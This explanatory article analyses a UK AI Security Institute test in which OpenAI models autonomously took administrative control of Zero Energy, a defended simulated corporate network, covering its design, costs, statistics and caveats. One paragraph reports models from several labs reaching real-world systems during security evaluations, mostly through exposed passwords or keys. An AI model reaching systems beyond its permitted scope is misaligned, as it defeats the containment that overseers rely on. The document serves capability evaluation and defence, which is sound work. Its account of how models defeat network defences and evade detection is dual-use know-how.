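# OpenAI models and the UK's Zero Energy hacking test

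## What happened, and what is a cyber range?

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It was the hardest hacking test the institute had built so far. Euronews covered the result the next day in *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The newer model's fastest attempt took five hours.

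The victim was a fictional firm doing commercially sensitive research, and the models worked without human help. AISI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both Astra models got in on every attempt they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", which Constantin (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that a solution had been expected some time in 2027, according to an AFP report published by Geo News as *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

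### The two British bodies

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set up in 2023. In its first two years it studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Besides hacking, it tests what models know about chemistry and biology, whether they could copy themselves onto other computers, and how hard it is for users to get round their safety rules.

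Part of this work depends on early access, and AISI gets some models before their launch, though the timing can be tight. AISI worked on a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from the 10th to the 13th of November, by Constantin's account. OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The copy that AISI tests can behave differently from the one that customers get. For Zero Energy, the models ran without their cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what a released model will do for a would-be attacker.

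The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises companies, public bodies and private citizens on how to protect themselves. AISI consulted the NCSC while building its harder tests, and NCSC staff helped to review the design of Zero Energy. When the results came out, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh was reacting to a test that the NCSC had helped to shape, so the alarm in his title is not a second, independent measurement of the models. The NCSC does add its own knowledge of how well British organisations defend their networks.

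### The three models

All three are large language models, general-purpose programs that write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. They were not built specifically for hacking. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it advertised the model's programming ability and shared a customer's praise for its legal work.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the models, in July 2026, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi reported that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but delayed public access because of what the model could do. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, which is easy to confuse with GPT-5.6 Sol but which AISI did not include in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, and only about two months after its release OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra,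 which succeeded every time it finished.

OpenAI grades the hacking ability of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", the level below "Critical". A model counts as Critical if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level, and OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch. The second criterion roughly describes Zero Energy, and AISI said that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

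### How a model works as an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers make it an agent, an AI model that works towards a goal on its own over many steps, by adding software that can act on the text. AISI calls this software a scaffold.

The work then proceeds in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the system's current state, then writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, including any error messages, to a running record. The model reads the updated record and chooses its next action. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, stops trying, or hits a limit on time or money. No person has to take part. The model does not need a correct plan at the start, because each result can change what it does next and a wrong guess often wastes only a few seconds and some text.

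A model's score depends partly on the quality of its scaffold. AISI found that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40% over that of the best models with only a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025. Still, the same model might have done better or worse on Zero Energy with a different scaffold.

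A run is one complete attempt from a fresh start. Testers need several runs because language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model can take quite different paths, and a single success might be luck. For most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI repeated each task ten times per model. GPT-6.2 Astra had twelve runs at Zero Energy.

AI companies measure and price the use of a model in tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run (half of the runs needed more, half less) used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, and roughly 55 million words, the length of several hundred long novels. Much of the text in a long agent run is usually repetition,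 because the model rereads the record at every turn and the same lines are counted again each time. The $168 covers only the use of the model, not AISI's staff or the five months they spent preparing the network.

### From a single puzzle to a whole network

For years, the usual way to measure hacking skill, first in people and then in AI models, was the capture-the-flag task. The designers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw in something small, such as a web page or an encrypted file. Whoever finds the flaw can read the flag, and submitting it proves that the solution works. A computer can check the answers, so testers can set many of these puzzles with little effort. But the solver has a large advantage over a real intruder. The solver knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and may need only one good idea to finish.

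A cyber range, named after the shooting range, is a simulated computer network where people can practise or measure attacks without touching real systems. Most ranges aren't used to test AI. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes one in Huntsville, Alabama, where the FBI trains its staff in a 22,000-square-foot replica town with houses, a hospital, a power company and 200 servers. American energy researchers use the *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range*, which connects power-grid hardware to simulations so that the industry can try out protections without affecting live systems. AISI uses its ranges to find out how far an AI model can get in an attack.

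Keeping such tests away from real systems has proved difficult in practice. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

A range is harder than a set of separate puzzles because its steps depend on one another. What the attacker learns on one machine may be useful only on a third, several hours later, and nobody confirms along the way that the attacker is on the right track. The Last Ones, an earlier and weakly defended AISI range, has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If it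 can retry each failed step once, the chance of failing a step drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 92%. Retries help less in real attacks, because an action that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, and a clumsy one can break the machine the attacker was relying on. Even so, noticing a mistake and recovering from it can matter more over a long chain than being slightly better at each step.

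Scores on single tasks can hide this. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared two of the same models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On separate, self-contained challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both. The gap between them on Zero Energy was much larger than those scores would suggest. The range's individual steps were probably harder too, so the need to link steps cannot explain the whole gap. But it is a good reason to distrust forecasts of what a model can do to a network if they are based only on self-contained challenges.

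### Zones, credentials and administrators

Companies usually divide their networks into zones and restrict connections between zones to contain intruders. According to Zorz, Zero Energy has three zones: one for ordinary corporate work, one for managing the network itself, and one for research and development. An intruder who gains a foothold, or first point of access, in the corporate zone should still be unable to reach the research zone.

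Credentials are the passwords, keys and similar secrets that let a user log in. A computer cannot see who is at the keyboard, so it treats anyone who presents valid credentials as their rightful owner. Intruders seek credentials because a stolen password can replace a technical attack, and its use can look like an employee logging in. In AISI's test, the models began on a machine connected to the company's network but had no credentials for it, like a visitor who has found a network socket in the lobby but has no staff pass.

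Some credentials give far more access than others. An ordinary account opens one person's files and a few shared programs, while an administrator account can create users, reset passwords, install software and change security settings. Doing this one machine at a time would be tedious in a network of any size, so each zone has a central directory, a database of its users, computers and permissions. The computers in the zone rely on its records.

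An intruder who controls the directory's administrator account therefore effectively controls the zone. They can give themselves access to any computer the directory manages, read what is on it, and turn off protections that would block them. Resetting one employee's stolen password does not remove the intruder, who can create another account.

AISI set the goal of gaining administrative control of the research zone, where the fictional company keeps its most valuable work. Success is easy to judge because a model either has that control at the end of a run or does not. However, that control covers only what the directory manages, so it does not extend to a backup disk in a locked cupboard or an outside service with separate logins. A thief would also still have to find the valuable files and get them out before anyone noticed.

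## How was the Zero Energy test built?

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles for AI models, but these were too simple and too unlike a real network, and few included any monitoring for intruders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the move to custom ranges with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. After a model completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges, including Zero Energy.

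*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the range as a "threat-modelled, security design reviewed enterprise network". The team wanted to know whether a model could find a way through such a network by itself when nobody had deliberately left one.

### The builders and the reviewers

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. SpecterOps specialises in mapping and closing the routes an intruder could take through a company's accounts and computers, which Frank (2026) calls attack path management in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*. The firm also runs ranges for testing AI, and customers can pick from dozens of ready-made scenarios or order one built around a specific attack path, according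 to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. In the same source, AISI thanks the firm for designing and building some of its earlier ranges.

SpecterOps, which helped to build the test, has ties to OpenAI, whose models passed it. In August 2026 SpecterOps signed the call named in Frank's title, and on 5 November it announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, through which it offers OpenAI's cyber models to its customers for authorised security testing (SpecterOps, 2026). This commercial link is a weak reason to suspect the range, because AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra five days later, by which time most or all of the building must have been over, and the NCSC had helped to review the design.

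Threat modelling means working out what an attacker would want and how they might try to get it, and choosing defences accordingly. For a company like the fictional one, the designers might start with the research files. They would list who and what can reach those files (researchers, administrators, the backup system), how an outsider might impersonate or take over each of them, and what would prevent it. Where nothing would, the network needs another defence or a different layout.

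In a security design review, experts check the plan for a network, including the diagrams, the access rules and the list of who may administer what. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage. But design review and threat modelling can only remove the attack routes that somebody thinks of, and a wrong setting in the finished network may not appear in the plan. Zero Energy had a wrong setting like this, which gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Companies usually look for such faults with a penetration test, in which hired hackers attack the finished system.

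### Three zones, three directories

In an undivided, or "flat", network, an intruder who controls one computer can often move to almost any other. Mannweiler, who covers technology in the US government, quotes an interviewee who used to lose sleep over a remote-access connection into a flat network.

Zero Energy's directories run on Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used directory software. Zorz reports that each of the three zones is a separate "forest", Microsoft's word for a complete directory with its own top-level administrators. Many companies have only one forest, which is why taking over Active Directory often amounts to taking over the whole organisation, as gHale (2026) explains in *Active Directory Remains Focus for Attackers*, an article on new guidance from American, Australian and other cyber agencies. The agencies describe 17 common techniques for doing this. In Zero Energy,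 taking over the corporate directory would not automatically give an intruder authority over the other two zones.

The management zone is meant to protect administrators' accounts. In many companies these are in the same directory as everyone else's, and an intruder may be able to get from a receptionist's account to an administrator's by stealing one set of credentials after another. Keeping the administrators' accounts in a separate zone makes that harder.

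No company can cut its network zones off from each other completely, though, because administrators have to reach the machines they look after, and researchers need email and payroll like other staff. An intruder might use any of these permitted connections to cross from one zone to another.

### What the protections are for

AISI followed many standard defensive practices, so Zero Energy is protected more like a carefully run company than a military system. Zorz names four of its protections, but there are evidently more. AISI had to switch off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons.

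With single sign-on, an employee proves who they are once, to a central login service, and the company's other programs rely on that check. Without it, each program keeps its own passwords. People reuse passwords, so a leak from a badly protected lunch-ordering site may expose the one for the accounts system. Single sign-on also lets the company use one central place to require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and to shut out someone who has left. But an intruder who gets the central service to accept a false identity, or takes control of it, may get into everything that relies on it.

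A computer often holds its user's login secrets in memory, so an administrator who reads email and manages servers on the same laptop exposes the company's most powerful credentials to attacks that arrive by email. A dedicated workstation, used only for administration, gives an attacker far fewer ways to reach those credentials.

Computers inside a company also exchange messages, which older networks mostly accept without checking that they are genuine. An intruder on such a network may be able to read the messages or send forged ones. Zero Energy's computers sign or encrypt this traffic. A signature is a short code that the sending computer calculates from the message and a secret key. If someone alters the message, or forges one without the key, the code will not match and the receiving computer can reject it. Encryption hides the contents of the message, which signing does not.

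Endpoint protection grew out of antivirus software. It runs on each computer and looks for known malicious programs and suspicious behaviour, such as a word processor changing system settings, and it can block what it detects. In a large company it would normally also alert a security team, but Zero Energy had only the automatic protection.

The protections overlap on purpose. If an intruder steals an employee's password, the login service may require a second proof of identity that they lack. If they get past that, they have an ordinary account in the corporate zone, on a computer where no administrator ever logs in. Their forged messages fail the signature check, and any programs they bring may set off the endpoint protection. To reach the research zone, they need a flaw at each of these points, or one flaw that bypasses several at once.

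### The goal, the instruction and the start

To show it had gained administrative control of the research zone's Windows computers, a model had to recover a stored secret belonging to the zone's built-in administrator account.

Zorz reports that the models received only this objective. They had no map of the network, no suggested order of work and no hint about which protection might be weak. Still, AISI's objective was more specific than the general goal in OpenAI's definition of a Critical model, because it identified the account to go after. A thief who wants a company's research must first work out which account is worth controlling.

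AISI intended the models to start outside the protected network, on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) equipped for security testing. They would then have had to take over one of the company's externally accessible machines before they could reach anything internal. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they had no credentials, and without internet access they could not look anything up or download extra tools during a run.

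Because of the fault in the set-up, the models started further inside the network than intended. In the next version of the range, AISI will test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. It should then be able to tell how good a model is at breaking in and at moving around afterwards.

### With and without a planted route

AISI's earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, tested whether a model could find a route that the designers had planted. The designers chose a chain of weaknesses and built the network around it, so they knew that a solution existed and what each step required. When a model gave up, they could see how far along the chain it had got.

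Zero Energy's designers tried to leave no usable flaws in the network. Until a model succeeded, nobody could be sure that the range could be solved, so a failure could mean either that the model was too weak or that the network had no usable flaw.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the testers think there is a 50% chance that a route exists, and a model then fails in all ten of its independent runs. If the model would find an existing route in 30% of its runs, the ten failures raise the probability that there is no route to about 97%. If it would find one in only 1% of its runs, the same failures raise that probability only to about 53%. The testers do not know which case applies, because they are running the test to measure the model's ability.

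One success removes this doubt for every model tested on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret if AISI had tested no other model, and might have been mistaken for evidence that the defences were sound. The Astra models' success showed that there was a route and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it. As Thesis9 notes, AISI accepts that the older model might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

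The main benefit of leaving out a planted route is that a success is stronger evidence of real-world hacking ability, because real companies do not plant routes for intruders. A planted weakness may also be easier to find than an accidental one, because its designer meant it to be found, and it is likely to be of a known kind that models have read about in training. A model may then solve the range largely by recognising its parts. Designers also cannot plant a flaw they do not understand, which becomes a problem once models may be better at this work than the people testing them.

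To solve Zero Energy, a model had to find something that AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC had all missed. The fault in the set-up complicates this because, although the designers had missed it, it lay in the test equipment, not in the defences they had planned for the fictional company. The models still had to defeat the protections inside the network, so the fault does not account for the whole success.

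Irregular avoids the problem of an artificial network by testing models on real products. It reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. Because the products are real, these flaws were neither planted for the test nor introduced by accident when it was built. But some may still be present in systems that people use, so Irregular describes them only in general terms, and outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to find.

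A drawback of AISI's approach is that nobody can say exactly how difficult the test is. Zero Energy had no list of steps to count before a model solved it, and another model might take different steps. Control of a zone is a much cruder measure of progress than a position on a 32-step chain. AISI considers the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but, according to Thesis9, admits that it cannot quantify the difference. AISI believed the range would last because of the expertise and effort that had gone into the defences, but one bad setting can undo much of that work without the designers noticing.

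AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy, but the first success makes it harder to compare them with the Astra models. If AISI repairs the flaws that the Astra models used, later models will face a harder network and their scores will not be comparable. Leaving the flaws in place would make the comparison fairer, but Zero Energy would then have a known route, much like the earlier ranges. Later models would also have help that the Astra models did not if their training data included a detailed account of the attack.

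## What did the models do, and what does "five hours" mean?

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research zone in all twelve runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven runs it finished, and Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The times and costs below are medians reported by Constantin.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
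|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, roughly a third of the model's median time. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the model would have scored one out of twelve, compared with six if the cutoff had been 15.4 hours.

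Euronews wrote in its headline that OpenAI "models" had cracked the test in five hours, but only the newer model was that fast. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days. Geo News named the right model, but its summary line also gave the time as five hours without qualification.

### The fastest run and the typical run

A model's fastest time depends partly on how many attempts it gets. If a "very fast" run is one in the quickest tenth of all the runs a model might produce, three attempts have a 27% chance of including at least one, and twelve have a 72% chance. With fifty attempts, AISI would probably have recorded a time below five hours, even though the model would have been no better. More runs make the median more precise but don't push it steadily up or down.

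The fastest time still matters to anyone who can run many copies of the model at once and needs only one to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $10 an hour, so running twelve copies side by side until the first one succeeded would have cost roughly $600, compared with $50 for the successful copy alone. On a real network, the twelve copies would also share computers, so they could get in each other's way and would be easier to notice.

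AISI must itself have run several copies of GPT-6.2 Astra at once, each on its own copy of the network. It had the model for four days, or 96 hours, but the twelve runs together lasted at least 124 hours, since half took about 15.4 hours or longer and none took less than 5.3.

Hours are also a slightly awkward unit for a language model. The time a run takes depends on how many steps the model needs, how quickly OpenAI's computers produce text, and how long each command takes to finish. The same model would finish sooner on faster hardware without being any more skilled. The number of tokens better reflects how much work the model did, and the cost is a better guide to who could afford the run.

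### How 73 million tokens can cost $168

Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the model's ordinary input price, those tokens would have cost $585 even if all of them were input. The actual bill was less than a third of that.

The difference comes from a discount on text that OpenAI's computers have recently processed and stored. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) from ModelIndex.ai, a site that compares AI prices, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for new text that the model reads and $40 per million for text that it writes. It charges $0.40 per million for the stored text, which includes most of the record that an agent rereads at every step.

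If AISI paid these list prices, between about 75% and 95% of the tokens in the median run must have been stored text for the bill to be only $168. The model can have written at most about 3.5 million tokens, or some 2.6 million words, which is a small part of the total.

GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper to run partly because OpenAI charges 20% less for it, at $8 and $40 per million tokens compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. At the newer prices, GPT-6 Astra's median run would have cost about $343 instead of $429. The lower prices account for about a third of the saving, and the rest came from the newer model using about half as many tokens, or a cheaper mix of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which says the new models get better results on demanding tasks while writing less.

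GPT-6 Astra's higher bill also shows how much a test result can depend on the token budget. If its mix of new, stored and written text was similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's, $429 would have paid for about 150 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI stopped each run at 100 million. With that limit on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra might have failed more than half the time. The gap between the two Astra models would then have looked like a difference in whether they could do the job, when it was mostly a difference in how long they took.

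The figures are also low because the models never failed. An attacker pays for failed runs too, so the average cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. If each run cost $168 and one in ten succeeded, a success would cost about $1,680 on average.

### Five months to build, five hours to solve

Several reports compare the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to pass it, but as Thesis9 points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks. A school can spend months writing an exam that a student finishes in three hours, but that doesn't mean the student works hundreds of times faster than the teachers.

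Attack and defence are also different jobs. AISI and its partners had to set up a working network and then try to close every way into the research zone. The model needed to find only one way through and could ignore any part of the network that did not help. Much of the building work, such as installing computers and creating accounts for fictional staff, does nothing to slow an attacker. The five months are also calendar time for a team, presumably including nights and weekends off, while the five hours are continuous running time for one copy of a program.

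The five months do matter to AISI, though. If a new range takes five months to build and a new model can solve it within four days of testing, AISI will struggle to build ranges as fast as models solve them.

To compare the model with people, AISI would have to time human experts on the same network, with the same starting position and goal. AISI's published human figure is for The Last Ones, a range that it estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The Last Ones has about 20 computers and a known chain of 32 steps, so its designers can judge how long each step should take and add up the times.

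Those 20 hours can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, because they are for different ranges and AISI cannot quantify the difference in difficulty. Zero Energy's designers also could not have made an estimate by adding up the time for each step, because they did not know of any steps. AISI could now show experts the route that a model took and ask how long they would need to follow it. That would probably give too low a figure, since much of the work was in finding the route and abandoning others that led nowhere, and some experts might never find a way in.

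Even a fair comparison would depend on whether we care about working hours, finishing time or cost. An expert needs two and a half working days to do 20 hours of work, while a model can run without stopping and finish by the next afternoon. Those 20 hours would cost $2,000 for an expert charging $100 an hour and about $200 for GPT-6.2 Astra. So a model could take more working hours than a person and still finish sooner and cost less.

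### What twelve out of twelve proves

A model that succeeded in all twelve runs might still fail in others. If its true success rate were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be 0.78¹², or about 5%. Statisticians often reject an assumption that would make the observed result that unlikely. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%, and GPT-6 Astra's, based on its eleven successes, is probably above about 76%. AISI published the counts, but the calculations here are the author's own.

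Twelve runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model with a true rate of 90% would get twelve out of twelve 28% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would do so 54% of the time. To show by the same standard that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 95% of the time, AISI would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $10,000 at the median price. That probably wouldn't be worth the money, because an attacker who fails one time in ten can try again, so the difference between 90% and 99% would rarely change anyone's plans.

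AISI's decision to leave out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run seems reasonable, because the model did not cause the fault. It does carry a small risk of bias, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted, and a run may be long because the model is struggling. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would make the score eleven out of twelve, or 92%, which hardly changes the overall result.

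GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes also don't show that it could never solve the range. Even a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 5% of the time. But luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the models. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had only three runs and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models would have three failures in fifteen runs, and the chance that all three were GPT-5.6 Sol's would be 1 in 455. If GPT-5.6 Sol had more runs and failed them all, the chance would be even lower.

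All of these figures describe one network. Each run started afresh on the same computers with the same settings, including the accidental head start. The twelve successes show reliable performance on this network, but they leave open how the models would do on another. If the successful runs all relied on one flaw, repairing it could turn all twelve into failures.

AISI has a sample of only one network from which to judge how the model would do on others. If AISI had picked that network at random from a large collection of networks like Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into only half of them, there would be a 50% chance of picking one it could solve, and it might then solve that one every time. Even if it could break into only 5% of them, the result would occur 5% of the time. So the standard that puts the model's success rate on this network above 78% puts its success rate across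 similar networks only above 5%. GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes do not help much, because they came from the same network.

The true figure across networks is probably much higher than 5%, because AISI had no reason to choose a network that would suit these models and had tried hard to build one that would defeat them. But this is a judgement about how AISI built the range, and more runs on the same range wouldn't settle it. AISI would learn more from twelve runs if each used a different network, although at five months per network that would be slow.

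Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets, with more mixed results. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real products and have four difficulty levels, from Easy to Elite. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the three lower levels but left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any Elite challenges. These targets are quite different from a company network, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Together, they show that a model can succeed every time on one difficult target and still fail on many others.

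Thesis9 reports that AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz says better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model might improve them. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect score on Zero Energy, so these changes could only make it faster, cheaper or slightly more reliable there. They might make more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, or to the Astra models on a harder range. The floor applies to what the models can do under the conditions of this test, so it does not guarantee a minimum success rate against real companies.

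### Did the models do original research?

AISI also saw the models behave in ways it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. According to its technical report, which Zorz quotes, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research" (quoted in CNA, 2026).

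Much hacking involves no research of this kind. An intruder finds out what software a company uses, looks up its known weaknesses and tries a ready-made program on each. Research begins when that fails. The researcher guesses how a system might behave in a situation its designers did not consider, tests the guess, and uses the result to make a better one. Most guesses are wrong, so the work takes many attempts and careful records, both of which are easy for an agent.

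However, AISI was testing new models on a new kind of range. Its earlier ranges had planted routes, which a model could follow with little need to experiment, so older models may have been capable of some of this behaviour without having to show it. The new models built tools partly because they could not download replacements when tools were missing or broken. The most useful comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, because it faced the same obstacles. If its records show that it also formed and tested hypotheses but chose poor ones, the Astra models are better at research. If it only tried known methods and then stopped, they are doing something that it did not do at all.

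How impressive the finding is depends on what "original" means. It could mean that the range's designers had not foreseen the attack, that the model worked it out rather than recalling it from training, or that no security researcher had described it before.

The attack was certainly new to the range, because the designers and reviewers would have closed any route they knew of.

There is also fairly good evidence that much of the work was new to the model. A model that had memorised a complete solution would not need to run experiments to find one, and Zero Energy had never been used before, so no solution to it could have been in the training data. But parts of the solution could have been, because the training data includes an enormous amount of text about computer security. The model may have taken an idea from an obscure article and experimented only to adapt it to this network. Human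 researchers work like this too, and we usually still call the result original if the adaptation was difficult enough. AISI can read the full records of the runs, so it can judge this much better than outsiders can.

It is much less certain whether anything was new to the field. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques, which could mean new to anyone or only new in this setting. A new attack can also consist entirely of known parts. The range's software lacked the most recent security updates, so its maker might already have known about a flaw that the models discovered for themselves.

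The same ambiguity affects the models' Critical rating, because the part of OpenAI's definition that fits Zero Energy requires "novel strategies" without specifying to whom they must be novel. Zero Energy strongly supports the rating if a strategy that the defenders did not foresee is enough, but the public evidence from the test does not establish the rating if the strategy must have no precedent anywhere.

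In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws, which are better public evidence of something new to the field. Most newly discovered flaws are new examples of familiar mistakes, so finding one is less novel than inventing a new type of attack, though it is still valuable work when many people have already examined the product.

The kind of originality involved may not matter much to a company under attack. Security software works partly by recognising known malicious programs. A tool that a model writes during the attack will not be among them, even if it is based on an old idea.

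## What does the test leave out of a real attack?

AISI lists many ways in which Zero Energy differs from a real company, and Zorz notes that these caveats fill much of AISI's technical report. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, which affects who could use the models this way but not how difficult the network was.

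### No active defenders

Zero Energy had no team or AI system to follow up on what its endpoint protection detected. A large company would normally have a security operations centre, a team that watches for alerts from the whole network, often around the clock. Its analysts can disconnect a computer or close a stolen account during an attack.

This probably made the test much easier, because the models spent a long time in the network and worked partly by trial and error. Failed logins and crashed programs leave traces, and an analyst may notice a pattern in them that no automatic rule covers. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance each hour of finding the intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape them 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. If the hourly chance were 20%, GPT-6.2 Astra's figure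 would drop to 3%. These hourly chances are invented, and the real chance would vary during an attack. Speed matters more on a watched network, so GPT-6.2 Astra's speed, its main advantage on Zero Energy, could decide whether it succeeds at all.

The models were not told to avoid detection. With that instruction, they might leave fewer traces, though they would probably need more time. The best public evidence on this comes from Irregular, which scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. So although GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, it is not noticeably better at hiding. Irregular's assessment does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be different.

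A security team doesn't always notice an attack, either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent red teams, hackers who imitate real attackers with permission, against two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The red teams gained control of a central directory at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to show how often defenders miss an attack, and human experts may be better than the models at staying hidden. Still, a security team at Zero Energy might well have missed some of the runs.

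AISI could learn more about this without building another range. If it kept the logs from the twelve runs, it could give them to experienced analysts and ask when they would have raised the alarm. Their answers would somewhat overstate how well they would detect a real attack, because they would know there was an intruder to find.

### Missing protections and old software

The Windows protections that AISI switched off include one that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read directly. When it's on, an intruder who takes over the computer doesn't automatically get the credentials of everyone who has logged in to it.

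Windows creates the sealed-off area with the same technology that lets one computer simulate another. Zero Energy's computers were already simulated, and the protection did not work well when one simulation ran inside another.

Switching the protection off made the test easier only if the models used secrets that it would have hidden. AISI can check this in its records. Leaving it on might have protected little, because Zero Energy's administrators had a dedicated workstation and would not have left their credentials on ordinary computers. Many real companies also have older machines that cannot run it.

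AISI had installed security updates only up to some point before September 2026, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Microsoft releases updates every month, so the Windows computers lacked at least those for September and October. Such a gap helps attackers, because a published update reveals that there was a flaw to repair. It helped the models less than it would help most attackers, because without internet access they could not look up what the missing updates were for.

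Zero Energy was probably no further behind on updates than a typical company. Delays of two or three months are common because companies test updates before installing them and put off restarting important machines. Updating the software between tests would also have given each model a slightly different network. The missing updates still matter for companies that update promptly. AISI could find out how much they matter by installing them and repeating the test. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price.

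### A small network with nobody in it

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the fictional firm's own machines, with no cloud services. AISI says "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", because most organisations rely on outside providers to check logins and supply some of their security tools.

As Thesis9 points out, the test network's small size gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. A network of 20 computers has 190 possible connections between pairs of machines, while one of 2,000 has about two million. An intruder cannot examine them all and may waste many hours on the wrong ones. But if one computer in a hundred has a serious accidental flaw, the small network has an 18% chance of containing any, while the large one will contain about twenty, and the intruder may need only one. A model can read quickly for days without a break,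 so it might well do better on the larger network, at least if nobody was watching for intruders.

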